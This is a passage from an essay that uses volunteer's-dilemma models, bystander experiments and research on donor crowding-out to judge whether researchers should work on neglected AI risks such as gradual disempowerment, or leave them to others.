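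If the ten identical researchers have one chance to choose, they fail 46% of the time and achieve 0.17W. With two chances they fail 26% of the time and achieve 0.25W, and with three they fail 17% of the time and achieve 0.30W. These figures assume that the measure is worth as much next year as this year, so delay does no harm. With more than one chance, the researchers act a little less often in the first year, because someone can still act later if nobody does.

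The researcher can rely on others more safely if she can check whether they have started while she still has time to step in. This kind of deference gets some support from Davidson's view that people can work on gradual disempowerment later. Deference fails if she never checks, or if each of the ten sees nine competent people who haven't started and takes their inaction as a sign that the measure isn't worth building.

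### When one person isn't enough

Designing a tax on AI companies' profits that governments would accept probably requires an economist, a lawyer and somebody who understands the technology. Game theorists often model such projects with a threshold. The project succeeds only if at least k people join, and everyone who joins gives up K whether or not it succeeds. Nöldeke and Peña call this game a "teamwork dilemma" when the threshold is above one.

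A volunteer now makes the difference only if exactly k − 1 others volunteer. With ten impartial people, any three of whom can carry out the project, she matters only if exactly two of the other nine volunteer. If those nine all volunteer with the same probability, the chance of that is never above 31%, whatever the probability is. So if K/W is more than 0.31, the only rule that all ten can follow in equilibrium is to do nothing.

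When K/W is 0.2, an assigned team of three would have a net value of 0.4W. Without assignment, one equilibrium is that nobody joins, because a single person would achieve nothing alone. In another, each person joins with a probability of 36%. The project then succeeds 77% of the time, but the expected net value is only 0.04W because so many people give up their other work for it or join a team that never reaches three. The tipping point between these equilibria is 11%. If people think their colleagues are less likely to join than that, joining isn't worth it, and participation falls to zero.

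In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013) use the term "defection trap" for the state in which nobody volunteers. In their model, a population with no volunteers stays that way, although it could sustain a substantial share of volunteers if enough people started at once. A fairly small reward, divided among whoever volunteers, is enough to get the population out of the trap. Regan's Whiff and Poof are in the same position when neither pushes the button.

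### When volunteers share the cost

In Weesie and Franzen's version of the dilemma, one volunteer is still enough, but all volunteers split the cost equally, so selfish players volunteer more often. With a cost-benefit ratio of 0.2, the chance that nobody volunteers is 1.2% for two players, 5.7% for ten and about 7% for very large groups, compared with 4%, 16.7% and 20% when each volunteer bears the full cost. Larger groups are still more likely to have no volunteer, because each player would still rather leave the work to others than share it.

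*On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) finds that players who repeat the game indefinitely and care enough about the future can sustain any arrangement with at least one volunteer. They keep to it because a single lapse would end the cooperation for good.

For impartial people, sharing the work removes the problem. If a task takes one researcher-year in total however many people share it, ten volunteers together give up no more time than one would, so all ten should volunteer. But dividing the work takes effort, as Weesie and Franzen acknowledge, and research is harder to divide than painting a community centre. Reviewing two hundred papers on how automation affects wages would be easy to divide, but working out a new theory of why states respond to their citizens probably wouldn't be.

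In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025) find that larger groups can be more likely to produce a volunteer if extra volunteers reduce the cost to each steeply enough. In their model, the benefit is 1 and each of k volunteers bears a cost of c^k, where c is the cost of acting alone. If c is 0.2, the cost to each is 0.04 with two volunteers and 0.008 with three. The chance that nobody acts falls from about 0.2% with two players to 0.1% with ten and 0.04% with a hundred. If c is 0.5, that chance rises with group size, as in the standard dilemma, from 11% with two players to 23% with ten.

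The assumption is strong, since in the first case a second volunteer reduces the group's total burden from 0.2 to 0.08. Few research projects take less than half as much total work when a second person joins. The assumption is more plausible for speaking out. An employee who reports a safety problem alone may lose her job, but a company can't easily punish fifty people who report it together.

### How research differs from a phone call

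One phone call restores the power, but one researcher may work on a problem for years without solving it, so a second attempt is useful as insurance. Suppose each person who tries to build the measure has a 30% chance of succeeding, and her other work is worth 0.1W. The first person adds 0.3W, the second 0.21W, the third 0.15W and the fourth just over 0.1W. A fifth would add only 0.07W, so the best plan is to assign four.

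If ten impartial people decide at random instead, each tries 38% of the time. They achieve 0.32W on average, while four assigned people would achieve 0.36W. The group therefore loses about a tenth of the value by not coordinating, whereas it lost two-thirds when one person was certain to succeed. Allowing for failed attempts is probably the most important correction to Diekmann's model for research, and it makes the dilemma milder. Where many people need to try, as in most of alignment, it matters less who they are, and the calculations with diminishing returns are a better guide. The dilemma remains severe for well-defined jobs that one competent person can finish, such as building a dataset or writing a standard.

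Selfish people may do worse than this when the question is hard. Ginzburg's *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) models voters who each put effort into establishing a fact and tell their contacts if they succeed. A voter with more contacts has more people to learn from, but all of them try less hard because they also expect to hear the answer from someone else. Better-connected voters end up better informed if success tends to come early or not at all, as with checking how a politician voted, but worse informed if it tends to come only after a lot of effort, as with finding out whether the politician is corrupt. Whether companies have gradually taken control of a legislature looks like a question of the second kind.

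Diekmann's model also assumes that one contribution can replace another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in this respect. The benefit everyone gets from a best-shot good depends only on the best single contribution, while for a weakest-link good it depends only on the worst. He illustrated the weakest-link case with an island where each resident builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Other goods fall in between and depend on the total of all contributions, which is how the earlier calculations treated a research field.

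The volunteer's dilemma is a best-shot game in which people either contribute or don't. The measure of human influence fits it well because economists will use the best one and ignore the rest. Keeping dangerous AI models from escaping or being stolen is closer to a weakest-link problem. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their models secure, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

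A contribution to a best-shot good matters only if everybody else fails, so confidence in the others is a reason to do something else. Confidence has the opposite effect with a weakest-link good, because a company's contribution matters only if all the others succeed. If each of ten companies has an independent 95% chance of staying secure, there is a 63% chance that nine of them all do and the tenth company's precautions decide the outcome. The tenth would have more reason to take care if the other nine became more careful, and it can't leave its own security to them.

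People can disagree about whether a good is best-shot or weakest-link. The specialists who each counted on another field were treating the economy, the state and culture as a best-shot good, in which one healthy system is enough. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how the three interact, people may need all of them to stay healthy, as with a weakest-link good. Economists who solved redistribution would then not have made up for a state that was no longer accountable to its citizens, whereas the researcher could safely leave the measure to a colleague who had promised to build it.

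## What people do when someone else could act

The equilibrium formula predicts that as a group grows, each member will act less often and the group will fail more often. In experiments, people in larger groups do usually act less often, but larger groups mostly fail less often than smaller ones. This is encouraging for the researcher, who only needs somebody to work on gradual disempowerment, not any particular economist.

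People may hold back for at least four reasons, which Campos-Mercade distinguishes:

- Strategic waiting: they are willing to act but hope that somebody else will do it first.
- Diffusion of responsibility: they feel less of a duty to act because others could.
- Pluralistic ignorance: they take one another's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.
- Fear of being judged: they worry about looking foolish if there turns out to be no problem. Psychologists call this evaluation apprehension.

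How people respond to hearing that a problem is neglected depends on why they have held back from working on it. Suppose the researcher tells an economist that nobody in economics is working on gradual disempowerment. If he was waiting for someone else to start, he now has a reason to start himself. If he doubted the risk because nobody seemed to be working on it, the news confirms his doubts. If he was afraid of ridicule, he has learned that he would face it alone.

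### A seizure over the intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested diffusion of responsibility after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched a murder in New York without helping. They put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. The student could not find out what anyone else was doing about it.

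| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one bystander reports, using Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of bystanders and P is the chance that each of them reports. By the time the victim's voice cut out, the larger number of bystanders had almost exactly offset each one's lower chance of reporting. This was not yet true earlier in the seizure. After 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five bystanders had no chance.

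All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. They had six minutes to report it, but nobody who waited three minutes did so. To Darley and Latané, the students who never reported it seemed stuck between guilt at doing nothing and fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment, rather than decided against helping. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

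Pluralistic ignorance can't explain the effect of group size here, because no student could see how the others reacted. Darley and Latané thought responsibility and blame both felt weaker when more people shared them. They also suggested that a bystander might think "somebody else must be doing something". Inaction based on that belief resembles strategic waiting, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

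The figures show that knowing others were listening made a large difference to what the students did, though they said afterwards that it had made none. If people are this bad at recognising the influence of others, the researcher can't judge whether her own deference is reasonable by how it feels, and has to check the forecast it is based on.

In one variation, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five students in that group reported the seizure before the voice cut out, so there was no sign that they left it to him. Five people are too few to prove much, and Darley and Latané pointed out that anybody can report an emergency, whatever their training. The researcher has a better reason to defer than these students had, because the economists and lawyers she is relying on are better qualified than she is to do the work.

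### Whether the victim gets help

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled decades of later studies and found that the presence of others generally makes an individual less likely to help. The effect is small to medium. According to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, the pooled results showed a weaker effect when the situation was dangerous, the attacker was present or helping carried a physical risk. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* draws a stronger conclusion from the same results: the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and other people's presence can even make someone more likely to help.

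One plausible reason is that people can tell a stabbing is serious without looking at how the crowd reacts. The article on street harassment also describes a study in which people read about violence on public transport and judged the milder incidents less serious when the story mentioned more passengers. Gradual disempowerment is more like the milder incidents, since its early signs may include rising incomes and cheap services.

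For a victim, what counts is whether anyone helps. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied this in *Would I be Helped?*, using street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster that ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Although more than three-quarters of bystanders did nothing, at least one intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

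Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference between the three countries, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. They noted that more recent research had questioned the newspaper account of the New York murder. However, they counted a calming gesture as an intervention whether or not it worked. They also counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including any friends with them, who have a stronger reason to step in than strangers do.

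*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reviews this and other research using camera recordings. It concludes that getting bystanders to act is not the main problem in serious emergencies, and that bystanders calm fights more successfully in larger groups that coordinate. The people in these recordings could see the danger, one another and the result.

### Random error and large groups

Economists have also had people play the volunteer's dilemma for money, because street recordings can't show what each person stood to gain or lose. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) used groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and each person played 20 rounds. Everyone received 1 if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. Volunteering cost a quarter of the 0.8 that each person gained when someone volunteered.

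People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which contradicts the theory. *Application*, an online chapter, re-analyses the data and uses Goeree and colleagues' explanation to estimate how often people volunteered. The table compares these estimates with the equilibrium. The failure rates follow from the volunteering rates if people choose independently.

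| Group size | Each volunteers: equilibrium | Each volunteers: fitted to data | Nobody volunteers: equilibrium | Nobody volunteers: fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Their explanation is random error. In the equilibrium, people respond perfectly to the odds. In the alternative model, called quantal response equilibrium, they usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Let d be the average gain from volunteering compared with abstaining. A person then volunteers with probability

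1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where λ measures how precisely people choose. If λ is zero they toss a coin, and if it is very large they hardly ever make a mistake. The data give a λ of about 11. Someone who would gain 0.1 by volunteering then does so about 75% of the time.

Errors pull everyone's chance of volunteering towards 50%. This does harm in pairs, where people should volunteer more often than that, but it produces extra volunteers in a group of 12, where they should volunteer much less often. According to the fitted model, a person in that group would earn about 0.13 more on average by leaving the job to the others. A fifth of people volunteer anyway, which is a small mistake for each of them but gets the job done for the group.

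"Error" in this model can include any motive that the payoffs leave out. People differed from one another more than random mistakes would explain, so Goeree and colleagues also tried versions in which some people enjoy volunteering or dislike duplicating someone else's effort. Plenty of people in research fields have unusual motives. A tax lawyer who takes up gradual disempowerment because of a novel she read may be misjudging how many others will work on it, but she still fills the gap.

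Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia choose once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the equilibrium rate of 29%. In the group of about 100, 21% volunteered, though the equilibrium rate was below 1%. When volunteering cost €8, 20% volunteered in groups of three and 18% in the largest group.

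All 16 groups with at least 15 members had a volunteer. Groups of three had one 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but if a fifth of people volunteer, a group that size will almost always have at least one volunteer, and any others will waste their effort. In the largest high-cost group, about 17 people each paid €8 for something any one of them could have secured alone.

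People who didn't volunteer mostly said they had expected others to. They were right in every group of 15 or more but wrong in many of the groups of three. Economics students volunteered less than other students, but a student's choice over a few euros is poor evidence about how professionals choose their research.

### Willing people who wait

Campos-Mercade added a clock to test whether people in groups had stopped caring or were waiting for one another. In his Copenhagen laboratory, a "victim" started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped. Each bystander had 24 points and gave up 4 by helping. In the main rounds, every bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait if nobody else had helped, and only the one with the shortest wait gave up the 4 points. If two tied for the shortest wait, both gave up 4 points.

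| Bystanders | Average wait that each chose | Average time until help came | Victims who got help | Bystanders who chose never to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.5 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 93% | 29% |
| 4 | 11.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 98% | 35% |

The averages count "never" as 20 seconds. Victims with more bystanders were clearly more likely to get help. They also got it sooner on average, but those differences could be due to chance.

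In Campos-Mercade's experiment, 61% of people helped the victim immediately when alone, but only 11% did with three others, and most of the rest still planned to help later. Pluralistic ignorance and the fear of misreading the situation could not explain the delay, because everyone knew exactly how many points the victim was losing. Being in a group led some people not to help at all, but it mainly changed when people helped. If they had simply felt less responsible, many should have switched to not helping. Campos-Mercade concluded that they were mainly waiting for someone else to go first.

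About 30% of bystanders never helped, and those who refused when alone also refused in 87% of their decisions in groups. This explains why the victims did better with more bystanders. If 30% of people never help, a lone bystander has a 30% chance of being one of them, but the chance that all four people in a group are is only 0.8%.

A few bystanders offered to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would pay 4 points to save the victim 1 to 4 points. Campos-Mercade suggests that they wanted to see themselves as people who would help, while hoping they wouldn't have to. A researcher who promises to work on gradual disempowerment if nobody else has done so by 2035 may be making the same kind of offer.

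Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came at the last moment. Waiting worked because the players could see the clock and act instantly.

### People who prefer to act themselves

In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) looked for people who would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. In groups of two to eight, everyone but one unlucky member received $10. If someone gave up $1 or $4, the unlucky member received as much as the giver had left ($9 or $6). People had 30 seconds to volunteer, and they could also choose the first or last possible moment. Only the earliest volunteer paid, and nobody learned during the round whether others had volunteered.

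Bergstrom and colleagues called people who volunteered at the first possible moment "let-me-do-it" types, because choosing that moment increased their chance of being the one who paid. "Last-resort" types would pay if nobody else did but preferred that someone else pay. "No-not-me" types would not pay even when they were the only person who could help. Another 12–19% volunteered partway through the 30 seconds and fit none of these types.

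| Cost of helping | Did the group learn who paid? | Let-me-do-it types | No-not-me types |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No | 22% | 21% |
| $1 | Yes | 36% | 17% |
| $4 | No | 15% | 40% |
| $4 | Yes | 19% | 42% |

When helping cost $1, another 38% were last-resort types if the payer stayed anonymous, compared with 29% if everyone in the room learned who had paid. Raising the cost to $4 roughly doubled the share of people who would not help at all. Public recognition produced many more eager volunteers when helping was cheap, but made little difference when it was expensive.

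Recognition also seems to have attracted some people who wanted to volunteer more than they wanted to pay. After each round, Bergstrom and colleagues asked volunteers whether they would want to be the one to pay if someone else had volunteered at the same moment. In most conditions, about three-quarters of those who had chosen the first moment said yes, but only about half did when helping cost $4 and the payer's name would be public. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that some people volunteer at once because it seems the right thing to do, even if they would prefer another outcome.

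The share of let-me-do-it types didn't depend on group size, so a larger group is more likely to include one. If 15% of people are this type, a group of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people sustain Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and bone-marrow registries. Only about one in fifteen new marrow registrants has an immune type the registry lacks, so most donors could have left the donation to another match. In the experiment, people who had joined a marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely to volunteer immediately, though only 23 registrants took part.

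These volunteers make it safer to leave a job to others, but they are less useful for directing effort to neglected problems. A let-me-do-it researcher may join 200 people working on takeover because she wants to be among those who prevent it. A last-resort researcher would switch to working on gradual disempowerment if she knew nobody else would, but she needs a way to find that out.

### Real work in teams of 300

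Doing a job is quite different from paying a few dollars. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate comments for hate speech. When the workers had finished, they were asked whether they would rate another 30 comments, which took most people between 8 and 17 minutes. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone on the team received €0.90.

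Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers did respond to incentives. 68% agreed to continue when their bonus depended only on their own decision, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. They had also noticed the size of their team, since 93% remembered it correctly. A repeat of the experiment with 2,733 people gave almost the same result.

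Workers who thought it likely that somebody else would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of what a selfish player would do. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people want to do what they believe their colleagues are doing, though workers who had already decided to volunteer may also have assumed that others would decide the same way. If people do follow their colleagues, emphasising how few researchers work on gradual disempowerment could discourage some of them from working on it.

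Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that the ratings' real use, in research on hate speech, explained why team size didn't matter. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among these workers, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. Among those who believed the ratings would be useful, it fell from 73% to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that usefulness explains the contrast, but the result fits the idea that people who care about a task pay less attention to how many others could do it.

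### From the laboratory to a research field

None of these experiments observed scientists choosing what to study. Most subjects were students or online workers who faced one clear task that any of them could do in seconds or minutes. The results are good evidence that somebody will report a model's leaked weights if thousands of people can see them, but much weaker evidence that somebody will spend five years working out why states might stop responding to their citizens.

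A large group succeeds because many of its members are able to act. For a research problem, the relevant group is the people with the right skills, who may be far fewer than those who have heard of the risk. If 15% of people prefer to act themselves, the chance that at least one will volunteer is above 99% when 50 people are capable of the work, 80% when ten are, and 39% when three are. Even 15% may be too high, since that is the share who were eager to give up $4, and committing a career is a much larger sacrifice.

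Each group in the laboratory also had only one task, while a research field has many open questions. Suppose a field has 100 people and 50 equally important questions, and 15 of the people will work on something neglected whatever the others do. If each of these 15 volunteers picks a question at random, each question has a 74% chance of being picked by none of them, so on average they will leave about 37 of the 50 questions untouched.

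Research takes years, so people mostly can't step in at the last minute as they did in the timed experiments. If disempowerment becomes hard to reverse in ten years and the necessary work takes six, the last useful moment to start is four years from now, and there will be no clear sign when it has passed. An economist who is waiting for someone else to go first can miss that moment without ever deciding not to help.

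People also disagree about whether AI safety research is needed. Even in the seizure experiment, 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had thought it might be fake. The laboratory games removed this doubt by telling everyone the payoffs. People deciding whether to work on AI safety face both this doubt and the fear of being judged, because someone who spends years on a danger that turns out not to exist may lose standing with colleagues. They may therefore hold back for all four reasons at once, while the laboratory games mostly tested strategic waiting.

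Strategic waiting also makes other people's inaction weaker evidence that a risk isn't real. Suppose the researcher gives the risk a 50% chance of being real, and she has nine colleagues who know whether it is and wouldn't work on it if it weren't. If each colleague were certain to work on a real risk, their inaction would prove that this one isn't real. But in the earlier example of ten identical researchers, each took on a worthwhile job only 7.4% of the time, so there was a 50% chance that nine of them would all leave it undone. At that rate, her colleagues' inaction should lower her estimate only from 50% to 33%.

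Everyone at a street fight can see whether it has stopped, but researchers often can't tell whether someone has started on a problem, and they may not know for years whether the work has succeeded. Participants in both the seizure experiment and the online job couldn't see what others were doing, yet the results were very different. The students in the seizure experiment hesitated, while in the online teams of 300 about 150 people volunteered for a job that needed one. So a researcher who has seen nobody working on a problem can't assume it is neglected. Several people may each have begun the same project without telling anyone.

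## Whether new effort displaces existing effort

If the researcher announces that she is starting work on gradual disempowerment, an economist who was about to do the same may decide he is no longer needed. The field then has no more people than it would have had without her. Economists call it crowding out when a new contribution leads others to contribute less, and crowding in when it leads them to contribute more. The earlier estimates of her marginal value held the number of other people fixed, at 20 or 2,000, so they leave out any effect of her choice on what others do.

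Economists have mostly studied this with money, by asking what private donors do when a government or another donor gives to the same cause.

### Why donors give less when others give more

Suppose Carla and Dev are the only donors to a small institute. Each has 120 and chooses the gift that maximizes x × G, where x is what that donor keeps and G is the institute's total income. Each donor does this by keeping as much as the institute receives in total, so each gives 40 and keeps 80, and the institute gets 80.

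If 20 of Dev's money goes to Carla, she gives 60 and he gives 20. The institute still gets 80, and each of them still keeps 80. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that such a transfer leaves these amounts unchanged even when one donor is far more generous than the other. For a given total, the amount each donor wants to keep doesn't depend on their income. Adding up the donors' budgets therefore gives an equation that contains their combined income but not each donor's share of it, so the total doesn't depend on who has the money.

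Taxes don't change the total either. If the government takes 10 from each donor and gives the 20 to the institute, each donor cuts the gift from 40 to 30, and the institute still receives 80. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended Warr's result to a more general model. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) adds that a subsidy for donors has no effect if taxes on them pay for it. In this model, the government can increase the total only by spending so much that private gifts fall to zero.

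Money from outside the group increases the total, but by less than the amount given. If a foundation gives the institute 30, Carla and Dev each cut their gifts by 10 and spend that money on themselves. The institute ends up with 90, a gain of only 10, because the grant displaced 20 in gifts.

These results hold only under strict conditions. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the total stays the same only if money moves between people who already give and all of them go on giving. Warr's proof also covers only a single public good, while donors to AI safety can choose among many. And the theory predicts that hardly anyone in a large population gives. Andreoni points out that this doesn't fit organisations like the American Red Cross.

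Andreoni's explanation is that people also enjoy the act of giving. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he calls this enjoyment a warm glow. Another donor's gift can replace what Carla's money does for the institute, but not what giving it does for Carla. The table shows how two such donors would respond to the foundation's 30, depending on their motives:

| What each donor cares about | Gift before | Gift after | Institute's total | Share of the 30 displaced |
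|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own spending and the institute's total | 40 | 30 | 90 | 67% |
| Both of these and some warm glow | 40 | 36 | 102 | 28% |
| Own spending and warm glow only | 40 | 40 | 110 | 0% |

(With g for the donor's own gift, donors in the middle row maximise x × G^0.5 × g^0.25, and those in the bottom row maximise x × g^0.5.)

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's prediction experimentally by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. Total giving to the public good stayed the same, as he predicted, though individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory requires.

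The model implies that the people who care most purely about results are the easiest to displace. The "let-me-do-it" types from the volunteering experiments, who want to do the work themselves, would keep working on gradual disempowerment after the researcher joined. An economist who only wanted somebody to do the work might leave, and how much his leaving matters depends on what he does instead.

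### What displaced effort does next

Suppose others withdraw c units for every unit that someone contributes. Let m be the marginal value of a unit spent on this problem, and v the value of a withdrawn unit in its next use. The contribution is then worth

(1 − c)m + cv

In the invented figures, m is 5,000 for an extra researcher in a field of 20 working on gradual disempowerment. If the economist she displaces works on takeover instead, v is 500. If he leaves safety research and does nothing else of value, v is zero.

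| Chance that she displaces someone | He works on takeover | He leaves safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 2,750 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 950 | 500 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 |

With full displacement in the middle column, the two of them swap places, so she does as much good as she would have done by working on takeover herself. Her move would do less good than that only if he went somewhere less useful than takeover. Even if he did nothing useful, she would have to be more than 90% sure of displacing him for her move to be the worse choice.

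She also has to apply the formula to the alternative, which is work on takeover. If a takeover team has one post and several good applicants, the runner-up would have done most of what she does there. If there is an 80% chance that someone equally good would have filled the post, and what that person does instead has no value, her work on takeover is worth 100 instead of 500. Established fields have more applicants per post, so ignoring displacement probably overstates the value of work on takeover more than the value of work on gradual disempowerment.

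Displacement loses no value when v equals m. Suppose a funder has 100 to spend on takeover and gradual disempowerment. It thinks the two risks are equally important and faces logarithmic returns on both, so it gives 50 to each. An outside donor then gives 30 to gradual disempowerment. The funder cuts its own grant there to 35 and raises its takeover grant to 65, so each risk receives 65 in total. In effect, half of the donor's gift has moved to takeover, but by the funder's values a unit does as much good there as it does on gradual disempowerment.

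If the donor disagrees with the large funder and thinks gradual disempowerment is ten times as important as takeover, half of her gift has in effect gone to takeover work, which by her values does a tenth as much good. Her gift is then worth 0.5m + 0.05m, or 55% of what she expected. Displacement therefore matters mainly to donors who give because they think the funder's priorities are wrong, and they need to check whether the funder will respond to their gifts.

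Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, models a community of like-minded funders as one agent with a shared budget. If outside money pays for something the community would have supported, the community moves its own money to the best opportunity that still lacks funding. abrahamrowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*, applies similar reasoning to people who influence other donors. Moving a grant from a project worth 9 per dollar to one worth 10 gains 1 per dollar, but moving it from a project worth 1 to one worth 5 gains 4, even though the project receiving the money is half as good as in the first case.

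GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has used this kind of accounting since 2017. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates it with a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 with its money, so the charity's $5,000 saves 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. Dividing the combined $10,000 by 1,000 lives would give $10 each.

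The formula gives the same answer if crowding in counts as negative displacement. Each charity dollar brings in one government dollar, so c is −1. A dollar spent on pills saves 0.1 lives, and the government's dollar would otherwise have saved 0.05. Each charity dollar therefore saves a net 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives, and $5,000 saves 750.

GiveWell guessed that there was about a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the marginal bednet distribution, and about a 30% chance for the marginal programme of preventive malaria drugs. Yet its adjustment for other funders' behaviour lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the bednet charity by only 20%, and that of the drug programme by 2%, because the other funders' money would still have done some good elsewhere.

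### Grants that stop charities from fundraising

Donations and government grants often rise together because both respond to need. After a hurricane, for example, the government and private donors both give more, which can hide any crowding out. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. To try to separate the effect of grants from the effect of need, they used changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect federal money but not donors' generosity.

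A simple comparison had shown almost no link between grants and donations, but by the new method, an extra $1,000 in grants reduced private donations by about $757. A charity that received $1,000 cut its spending on fundraising by about $141, and each dollar of that spending had been bringing in more than $5. This cut was enough to explain the whole fall in donations, and donors may even have given slightly more than before for a given amount of fundraising.

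The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about $180 to $1,340 per $1,000, and it also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out those that deal with crime and law lowers it to about $550, while adding environmental charities raises it to about $1,260. The finding about fundraising varies less, since changes in fundraising account for at least 70% of the crowding out in every version.

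In Warr's model, nobody can prevent crowding out, because the donors already have the outcome they want. Crowding out can also occur because a charity cuts its fundraising. For example, a safety organisation that wins a large grant may cancel its appeal to other donors, who may never learn that anything has changed. In that case, the funder can ask the organisation to keep raising money.

Other studies disagree about how much crowding out occurs, and even about whether it occurs. *Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2016), a review of earlier research, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed donations falling as government support rose, while the rest showed the opposite. On average, an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with an increase of 6 cents in studies of real donations.

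Both averages are probably misleading. Andreoni and Payne note that participants in an experiment know exactly what the government has given, while real donors often don't. Experiments therefore measure how people respond to government giving they know about. Studies of real donations include donors who don't know what the government gave, but unless they correct for the hurricane problem, these studies also count giving that would have risen anyway. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, an updated review, finds little evidence that public spending reduces gifts of money or time.

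Some donors may respond to government spending by switching causes. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (de Wit, 2017) compared 19 countries and found that higher public spending on health and social protection went with more private giving to the environment, international aid and the arts. With so few countries, this could easily reflect other differences between them. If donors do switch causes, v is well above zero, because the money stays in charity. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) compared four theories and found that none explains all these results.

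### Public research and private research

If governments pay for basic research, companies may spend less on their own research because the government has done the work for them, or more because they can build on the results.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested whether public research funding displaces private funding, using data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. Because governments might fund research in industries that are already growing, the three economists used changes in military research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on commercial promise. A 10% increase in publicly funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry by about 5%. In an industry where companies spend four times as much on research as the government does, that is $2 of extra private research for each extra public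 dollar, so c would be −2.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency's rules for ranking applications give some research areas more money than others for reasons that have little to do with how promising they are. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

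Both results count as crowding in, but they concern research that companies can profit from. If a public laboratory found a cheap way to detect hidden faults in a model, companies might well spend more on using it, but they probably wouldn't spend more in response to a public study of how people lose influence over the economy.

For the researcher, other academics matter more than companies. If her measure of human influence gives economists something to publish on, c could be negative for her too. A study of patents can't settle this, because economists choose their topics for different reasons than companies do.

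### One very large funder

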